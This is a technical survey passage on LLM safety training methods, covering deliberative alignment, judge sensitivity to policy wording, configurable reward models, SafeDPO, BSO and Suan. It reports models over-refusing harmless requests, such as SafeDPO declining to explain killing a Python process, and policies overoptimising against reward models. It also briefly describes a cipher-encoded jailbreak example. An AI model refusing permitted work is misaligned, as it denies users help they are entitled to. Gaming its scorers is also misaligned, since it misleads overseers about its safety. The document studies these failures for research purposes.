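| Stage | Can the model read the policy? | Can the judge read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and filtering examples | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No, it learns to recall it | No judge |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Answering users | No | No judge |

People don't have to label the reasoning or the answers. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods in a letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

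OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, and XSTest, which tests over-refusal. o1 had the best combination of results on the two tests. It also handled types of safety request that its training had not covered well. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching it the rules.

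An outside study of smaller models found that their old behaviour persisted after training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on examples written by larger reasoning models. The models learned to reason about safety but still gave harmful answers. For many requests that a model had answered harmfully, more than half of eight new attempts were safe.

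When the model wrote a harmful answer, its internal representation of the final token was closer to that of the original model, before the training, than when it wrote a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore sampled eight answers and kept the one whose representation was least similar to the original model's. This cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, and by 22% to 48% in models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores by 8% on tests of mathematics and 11% on tests of general knowledge. The study used a single classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the examples, supply the reward and judge the results, so any kind of harm it misses would also be missing from the reported failures.

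### What OpenAI has changed since

The training that Yuan and colleagues developed for GPT-5 builds on deliberative alignment. A judge model with access to the written policy still filters the fine-tuning examples, but these now teach three kinds of response instead of two: a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the scorers receive only the request and the final answer, so they do not directly reward or penalise the model's written reasoning.

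OpenAI also asked people to compare GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, without showing them its safety policy. The raters judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge given the same rules as the judge used in training. However, the two models differ in other ways, and in a controlled comparison where only the safety training differed, the safety ratings were closer, at 90% and 87%.

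The rules also changed. The old policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may give an overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. The new rule is more sensible but harder to apply, because a judge has to estimate how much an answer would help a criminal.

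Some models that judge content against written rules are themselves trained on human judgments. OpenAI describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which reads a policy and classifies content under it. OpenAI first trained it by rewarding it for reproducing correct human judgments. It also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models built on the same approach. OpenAI found that these small models beat GPT-5 Thinking on a test that gave each model several policies at once and required it to get every label right.

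OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports safety results under the heading of safe completions. It also describes stricter rules for users under 18, which OpenAI built into the model's training. Because its policies and graders change over time, OpenAI warns against comparing scores directly with those in earlier system cards. Editable rules therefore make it harder to tell whether a new model is safer or the standard has changed.

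### Do judges follow the meaning or the wording?

Written rules remove one source of error, which is disagreement among labellers. In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed on only about two thirds of pairs. Developers can also read a rule and correct it. But a judge still has to interpret the rule, and a classifier often decides which rule applies. In the Rule Based Rewards experiments, automatic labels determined whether a prompt called for refusal or compliance. People agreed with only 85% of the labels that called for compliance and 90% of those that called for a hard refusal. If a label wrongly calls for refusing a safe request, even an accurate grader will reward the policy for refusing it.

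Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether a judge's verdict depends on how a rule is phrased. The judges read a safety policy and records of AI agents at work, then classified the agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning by altering the sentence structure, swapping in synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved six properties, such as the scope of the rule and the strength of its prohibitions.

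Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens and subtracted that rate. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

| Judge | Changes on repeating the same prompt | Extra changes, all rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes, strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
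| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Rewording the policy had a statistically significant overall effect for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. It affected clear cases as well as borderline ones. In one clear case, an agent's record was labelled unsafe in every repeat, but safe when an irrelevant exception was moved to the start of the policy.

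In Weng and colleagues' experiments, every judge changed at least four times as many verdicts when the policy became more lenient as when only its wording changed, and almost all of the changes under the more lenient policy went in the expected direction. These results don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The judges respond to the policy's content and, to a lesser extent, to its phrasing.

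The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred in clear cases after a rewording that kept the meaning. These figures include changes that would have happened without the rewording. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge, the figure is 31%, even though rewording caused no extra changes. The lack of extra changes suggests that more capable judges may be less sensitive to wording, but this is only one model.

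The two kinds of instability affect training differently. Random changes between repeats add noise, which mostly weakens the learning signal. A policy's wording usually stays fixed during a training run, so any error it causes will recur whenever a similar answer comes up. Yue and Vance's experiments suggest that such errors are most likely to spread if they affect a whole type of request.

Averaging over several judges or several phrasings could be an inexpensive way to remove much of the wording effect, because different judges changed their verdicts on largely different cases. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. By contrast, safety judges tend to share confident misses. Weng and colleagues suggest testing equivalent phrasings in future work.

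### A reward model that reads the rules

Another approach is to train the scoring model to respond to changes in the rules. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that takes a conversation, an answer and a written list of safety rules, and returns a label and a score between 0 and 1. A developer can change the rules without retraining this model, but still has to train the policy on the new scores.

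Its training data reuse existing conversations, including some from BeaverTails, but vary the rules. In one procedure, a reasoning model turns a safe example into an unsafe one by inventing an additional rule that the answer breaks, so the scoring model cannot rely on a fixed idea of harm.

A second procedure teaches degrees of strictness. A language model divides a category such as violence into subcategories, orders them by severity, and writes guidelines that forbid more or fewer of them. The guidelines don't always work as intended, so Jiang and colleagues use a safety classifier to check each pair of stricter and more lenient guidelines. They keep a pair only if they are at least 95% confident that the stricter guideline flags more than 95% of the conversations flagged by the lenient one. If the lenient guideline flags 100 conversations, the stricter one must flag at least 99 of them.

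For the same answer under the two guidelines, let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the odds that the model calls it safe. The loss should then be

$$-\log \sigma\big(\ell_{\text{lenient}} - \ell_{\text{strict}} - m\big)$$

where the margin $m$ sets how far apart the two should be. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, except that it compares two sets of rules instead of two answers. (The published formula has $\ell_{\text{lenient}}$ and $\ell_{\text{strict}}$ the other way round, which would teach the model to be more lenient under stricter rules. This is presumably a misprint.)

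The model reached F1 scores of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, two tests with changing safety rules. Jiang and colleagues also report that policies trained with it balanced helpfulness and safety better. They go too far in arguing that ordinary safety classifiers cannot serve as rewards because their probabilities are either too extreme or too flat. Lee and colleagues made policies much safer using the probabilities of a ready-made judge.

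No one had to label new conversations, but language models and a classifier made the decisions in place of labellers. When the researchers checked 100 of the retained guideline pairs by hand, 85 had the intended order of strictness. The method also addresses only half of the problem that Weng and colleagues describe, because both procedures change what the rules mean and neither teaches the model to give the same score when only the wording changes.

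### Relying less on a scorer

*AlphaAlign* (2025) reduces the scorer's role and needs only a label marking each prompt as harmful or harmless. The policy earns a safety reward if it refuses a harmful prompt in the required format and gives an explicit reason, and it loses reward for refusing a harmless one. A separate reward encourages helpful answers to harmless prompts.

This replaces the difficult question of how harmful an answer is with the easier one of whether it is a refusal. The difficult judgment is now in labeling the prompts, which a person or model has to do before training. As in Rule Based Rewards, a wrong label trains the policy to refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one. The helpfulness reward still needs a scorer. A reward for refusing is also a poor fit for requests with both innocent and dangerous uses, for which OpenAI now wants a safe partial answer.

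*PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model on answers it wrote with the policy text in its context. As in the first stage of deliberative alignment, the model sees the rules while the training examples are being made and must later follow them without seeing them. Because the model interprets the rules itself, any misreading goes into the training examples, and training on them cannot correct it. Self-voting had a similar limit in the trivia experiments, where the model's own confident mistakes were treated as correct answers.

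## SafeDPO: safety training without a reward model

Written rules change how a reward model scores answers, but training still depends on those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. SafeDPO, which a team at LG AI Research presented at ICLR 2026, adapts DPO to safety. It needs each pair to be ranked for helpfulness and each answer to be labelled safe or unsafe.

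### The policy as its own reward model

DPO starts from the formula for the best possible policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty, which the first section derived. RLHF uses the formula to go from rewards to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

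The last term is impractical to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is an *implicit reward* for every answer, $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Writing $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, and making the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

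$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big]$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form of reward can represent any reward function, up to a per-prompt constant that doesn't affect training.

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference model gives a refusal 40% of the time and a harmful answer 40% of the time. Partway through training, the policy gives the refusal 60% of the time and the harmful answer 10% of the time. Their implicit rewards are $0.5 \ln 1.5 = 0.20$ and $0.5 \ln 0.25 = -0.69$, so the implied probability that people would choose the refusal over the harmful answer is 71%. If people actually choose the refusal 90% of the time, training continues until it is 81 times as probable as the harmful answer.

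Training on a pair raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. The weight is large while the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks once the policy ranks it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### From a limit on average harm to a ban

People often find a harmful answer more helpful than a refusal, so DPO on helpfulness rankings can train a model to give harmful answers. Safe RLHF limits the average harmfulness of the policy's answers. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) instead requires that the policy never give an unsafe answer. In the formula for the best policy, this amounts to giving unsafe answers a reward of minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

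A large finite penalty $C$ has nearly the same effect. Let $\delta$ be the smallest share of safe answers that the reference model gives to any prompt. The best policy gives unsafe answers with probability at most $\epsilon$ if

$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

A penalty of 10.9 is enough when helpfulness rewards span 10 points, with $\delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Almost all of that penalty is needed to outweigh the reward of the most helpful harmful answer.

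Training needs no numerical penalty, because the ban has a simple effect on comparisons: a safe answer beats an unsafe one every time. SafeDPO therefore edits the preference data. It keeps a pair if the preferred answer is safe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them, and if both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then trains with the DPO loss plus a safety margin $\Delta$:

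$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - (h_l - h_w)\Delta\big)\big]$$

Here $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, so the margin applies only when the preferred answer is safe and the other is unsafe.

In an example from Kim and colleagues' conference slides, a user feels upset and might do something bad. One answer offers help with coping, another flatly refuses, and a third tells the user to act on the feeling. Adding a fourth answer that is also harmful gives three kinds of pair. The table shows the strength of the push for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$, the margin used in the main experiments:

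| Ranking for helpfulness | SafeDPO's edit | Push at the start | Push when $\hat r_w - \hat r_l = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with coping beats flat refusal | Keep | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Harmful advice beats flat refusal | Swap, so the refusal wins | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One harmful answer beats another | Drop | none | none |

Plain DPO would have pushed the policy towards the harmful advice in the second pair, with a strength of 0.50. SafeDPO pushes it towards the refusal instead, and the push falls to half only when the gap in implicit reward reaches 10. At that point, the refusal's odds against the harmful advice have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about 2.7 per token for answers of 100 tokens.

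Kim and colleagues prove that the margin $\Delta$ doesn't change the best policy, since that policy gives unsafe answers zero probability with or without it. The margin does change how training reaches that policy. Helpfulness declined at $\Delta = 50$, and they suggest keeping $\Delta$ between 0 and 10.

When both answers to a prompt are harmful, SafeDPO drops the pair, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. The prompt may be an especially effective attack, and the theory doesn't account for losing it.

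### Results against Safe RLHF

The team trained every method except SACPO from the same Alpaca-7B model, using about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project. They ran Safe RLHF on this fixed dataset, without the repeated rounds of attacks and new labels that produced Beaver-v3. They tested a published model for SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The Beaver reward and cost models and GPT-4 scored the answers to the test prompts. GPT-5.1 scored answers to XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

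| Method | Safe answers (Beaver) | Safe answers (GPT-4) | Helpfulness (Beaver) | Safe answers to harmful XSTest prompts | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness ranking | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10.0 | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness ranking | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.8 | 86.0% | 2.4% |
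| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.6 | 100% | 12.4% |

The helpfulness scale sets the starting model at 0 and DPO on helpfulness rankings at 10.

Human annotators saw almost no difference in safety between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, although SafeDPO appears clearly safer in the results above. Five annotators judged two answers to each of 100 test questions and rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% of Safe RLHF's. They found the two about equally helpful, at 49.9% and 49.7%. Because they judged nearly 6% of SafeDPO's answers unsafe, GPT-4's perfect score is too high.

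SafeDPO refused 31 harmless prompts on XSTest, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Asked how to kill a Python process (a running program), it recommended consulting an IT professional. It also advised against crushing an empty soda can without an adult's permission. Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to alarming words in the prompts and to SafeDPO's strict ban on unsafe responses.

Some of SafeDPO's advantage over Safe RLHF may still be real. When GPT-5.1 compared pairs of answers that were both safe, it rated SafeDPO's more helpful 59.7% of the time. SafeDPO also had better average reward and cost scores from the Beaver models across three random seeds, with less variation.

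Two ablations help explain the result. Removing the pairs with an unsafe winner, without swapping any, produced safe answers only 49.8% of the time, so training needs pairs in which the harmful answer loses. Adding the margin to DPO on harmlessness rankings raised the share of safe answers from 76.8% to 93.9%. Kim and colleagues mainly credit the edited pairs, but this increase suggests that the margin can also greatly improve safety when the data already favour safer answers.

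The team also found a clear case of overoptimisation in Safe RLHF. They scored both policies with the first-round Beaver models, which closely resemble the reward and cost models that Safe RLHF had trained against. On a scale from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, Safe RLHF got 10 and SafeDPO got 1.3. Safe RLHF's lead disappeared when the team used GPT-4 or Beaver models trained on data from all three rounds. A developer who tested the Safe RLHF policy only with models like those used in its training would have badly overestimated it.

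### Where the savings come from

Training the policy with SafeDPO took 1,388 seconds on a machine with 16 A100 processors. Safe RLHF took 35,200 seconds, about 25 times as long. SafeDPO therefore used roughly 6 processor-hours and Safe RLHF 156. At the earlier assumed price of $5 per processor-hour, SafeDPO cost about $31 and Safe RLHF about $780.

Fitting the reward and cost models took only 37 minutes of Safe RLHF's nearly ten hours. The rest went to reinforcement learning, during which the policy has to keep generating new answers. Most of SafeDPO's time savings therefore come from training on fixed answers, and a developer who already had good reward and cost models would save almost as much by using it.

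The memory savings do come from removing models. SafeDPO needs only the policy and the reference model, which take 126 GB by the earlier estimate, a third of Safe RLHF's 378 GB.

SafeDPO also needs no harmlessness ranking, which saves labour and removes the safety judgment that the BeaverTails labellers agreed on least. People still have to rank answers for helpfulness and label their safety.

### Methods that keep more of the machinery

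Earlier extensions of DPO tried to keep Safe RLHF's balance between reward and cost. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) introduced Constrained DPO in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. The method scores each answer by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, relabels the pairs by that score, trains with DPO and adjusts $\lambda$. They report higher rewards than a Safe RLHF approach under the same safety limit.

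One-shot dualization (Huang et al., 2024) finds the best $\lambda$ before training the policy, then builds one set of preference pairs from the combined score. Both methods avoid reinforcement learning but still need reward and cost models, or language models that play the same role, to construct their data. Errors in those models therefore affect the policy through the preference labels.

Kim and colleagues tested both versions of one-shot dualization. The version with separate reward and cost models gave safe answers less than half the time at every setting they tried. The other version's rate of safe answers reached 90.6%, but its helpfulness score was only 0.6.

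SACPO, which Wachi and others proposed in 2024, trains the policy first for helpfulness and then for safety. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes further variants, including one that generates harmful answers with toxic words and trains the policy to make them less probable. SafeDPO is different from the "Safe-DPO" in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024), which is plain DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers, without SafeDPO's edits or margin.

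### BSO: a family of losses that includes SafeDPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive SafeDPO's loss from a more general method called Bregman Safety Optimization. They subtract a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer. The best policy then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers, and training tries to match that ratio. They define

$$R_\theta = \left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]^{\beta} e^{-C(s_w - s_l)}$$

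where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. For the best policy, $R_\theta$ equals the odds that people would find $y_l$ more helpful than $y_w$. Any strictly convex function $h$ gives a loss that reaches its minimum there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BSO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(R_\theta^{-1})\big]$$

One choice of $h$ reduces the loss to $\mathbb{E}[\log(1 + R_\theta)]$, which is SafeDPO's loss with $C$ as the margin.

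In SafeDPO the margin affects only the course of training, but in BSO's theory it also changes the best policy, which gives unsafe answers less often when $C$ is larger. The practical version of BSO also swaps and drops pairs, so the safe answer is preferred in every pair that has one safe and one unsafe answer, and a finite $C$ no longer determines the optimum. Nguyen and colleagues edit the pairs because training with a large penalty alone is numerically unstable.

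BSO's default loss differs from SafeDPO's mainly in how hard it pushes on mixed pairs. SafeDPO's push is $R/(1+R)$, which never exceeds 1. BSO's is $(R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda})/4$, where $\lambda$ is a setting unrelated to Safe RLHF's multiplier. With the preferred value of $\lambda = 0.2$, these are the pushes on a mixed pair at the start of training:

| Margin or penalty | SafeDPO | BSO |
|---|---|---|
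| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 30 | 1.00 | about $10^{15}$ |

A pair of two safe answers gets a push of 0.5 under either method. At $C = 30$, the published formula therefore gives such pairs almost no influence in any batch that also contains a mixed pair. The team capped the size of each update, which prevents very large steps but does not restore the balance within a batch. The weak influence of these pairs is hard to reconcile with the team's explanation that pairs with equal safety help to preserve helpfulness.

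BSO is sensitive to its settings. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight penalties from 5 to 50 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Low penalties improved safety only a little, and penalties of 40 or more reduced helpfulness without improving safety further. Even at the best penalty, 30, BSO was only slightly safer than SafeDPO. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.6 made both safety and helpfulness collapse. By contrast, SafeDPO's share of safe answers stayed high for every margin from 0 to 20.

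With its best settings, BSO scored higher than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO in both helpfulness and safety, on the small model and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The team reports no similar search for the other methods' settings, so some of BSO's advantage may come from tuning.

### The scoring models that remain

Scoring errors can still affect a policy trained without a reward model. SafeDPO's safety labels have to come from people or a classifier, and each label directly determines what the policy learns from a pair of responses.

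If a labeller marks a harmful answer as safe, SafeDPO keeps the helpfulness ranking. When that ranking favours the harmful answer, SafeDPO pushes the policy towards it with an initial strength of 0.5. If the labeller instead marks a harmless, useful answer as unsafe and the other answer is a refusal, SafeDPO treats the refusal as the preferred answer and pushes the policy towards it with an initial strength of 1.0. False alarms therefore have about twice the initial effect of misses, and their effect lasts longer. This could explain some of SafeDPO's over-refusal, although nobody has tested it.

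Contradictory labels also undermine the proof that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged. If the labels reverse one mixed pair in ten, training settles at an implicit reward gap of 2.2 without a margin and about 12.1 with $\Delta = 10$. The policy still favours the answer that wins most often, but it becomes far more certain than the labels justify.

Researchers still use reward and cost models to compare the finished policies. BSO's main comparison uses the Beaver reward and cost models trained on all three rounds of Safe RLHF data. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the reward model ranked 73.95% of pairs correctly for helpfulness. The cost model ranked 70.44% correctly for harm and classified 85.83% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. If the cost model made mistakes equally often on every kind of answer, even a perfectly safe policy would get a safety score of about 86%. SafeDPO scored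 96.9%, so the cost model must either make fewer mistakes on SafeDPO's answers or classify harmful ones as safe more often.

The human evaluation suggests that most of those answers are safe. But the evaluator models and the policies learned from labels collected by the same project, so they may make the same mistakes. Pandit and colleagues also found that a Safe RLHF cost model misclassified most harmless prompts in a benchmark because it reacted to keywords. An evaluator that does this would give better scores to a policy that avoids alarming words, even where those words are harmless.

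Nguyen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4, a language model from outside the Beaver family, judge the Llama policies, and it also ranked BSO first on both measures. This makes the safety result more credible, but it is weaker evidence about helpfulness because language models tend to rate safe answers as more helpful. For example, GPT-4 gave SafeDPO 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and the starting model 4.3, but Kim and colleagues' annotators called 49.9% of SafeDPO's answers helpful and 86.8% of the starting model's. The annotators were told to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if it was harmful.

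### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate score to exploit, but it can still overoptimise, as Rafailov et al. reported in a 2024 paper on direct alignment algorithms, the group of methods that includes DPO. This can happen when every recorded label favours the same answer in a pair. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grows, and no finite gap minimises it. In that case, the coefficient $\beta$ changes the speed of training but doesn't limit how far the policy can move. SafeDPO deliberately creates this situation for every pair with one safe and one unsafe answer.

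The loss also depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives a good refusal 20% of the time and a harmful answer 10% of the time. If training reduces these to 5% and 0.1%, the loss improves even though the good refusal has become less likely, because it is now 50 times as probable as the harmful answer instead of twice. The other answers, which nobody has labelled, now make up 94.9% of the total instead of 70%. Researchers call this fall in the probability of preferred answers *likelihood displacement*.

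Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, observed this when they trained a Gemma model with DPO and SafeDPO. They also compared the methods on eight families of open models. Models trained with DPO or SafeDPO were among the best at resisting harmful requests, but they refused more harmless ones and wrote worse answers. IPO, a variant that sets a fixed target for the gap, avoided these problems but improved safety only slightly.

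Their own method, Suan, uses this loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 1, has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's margin, so the push to favour the better answer weakens sooner once that answer is ahead. The second term penalises each answer separately for moving away from its reference probability, so lowering the probability of both answers incurs a penalty.

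Suan was nearly as safe as DPO while keeping refusals low and answers useful. Raising $\beta$ kept Suan's policy closer to the reference model, but did not reliably do so in DPO or SafeDPO. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings in their own experiments but used the published defaults for the other methods. They did not compare Suan with Safe RLHF or other reinforcement learning methods.

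Other researchers also doubt that DPO's single comparison suits safety training. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) proposes replacing it with two objectives. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report severe overfitting and trace it to models understanding one answer in a pair better than the other. To correct this, they adjust how strongly training acts on each answer.

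### Fixed answers or fresh ones

SafeDPO is fast because it doesn't sample new answers from the policy during training. This also means it can't detect when the policy starts to give harmful answers unlike those in the data. Reinforcement learning does score the policy's current answers, although the scores may be wrong.

In a December 2025 comparison, reinforcement learning with reward models worked better than supervised safety training for models that reason before answering. This is only indirect evidence against SafeDPO, because SafeDPO also learns from bad answers, while ordinary supervised training only imitates good ones. The SafeDPO experiments used short answers from models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work on long chains of reasoning.

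Developers could run SafeDPO in rounds, sampling new answer pairs from the current policy each time. This would keep the training answers up to date but require new safety labels in every round. If developers used a classifier to label the answers and save money, its systematic errors would affect the policy much as a reward model's do.
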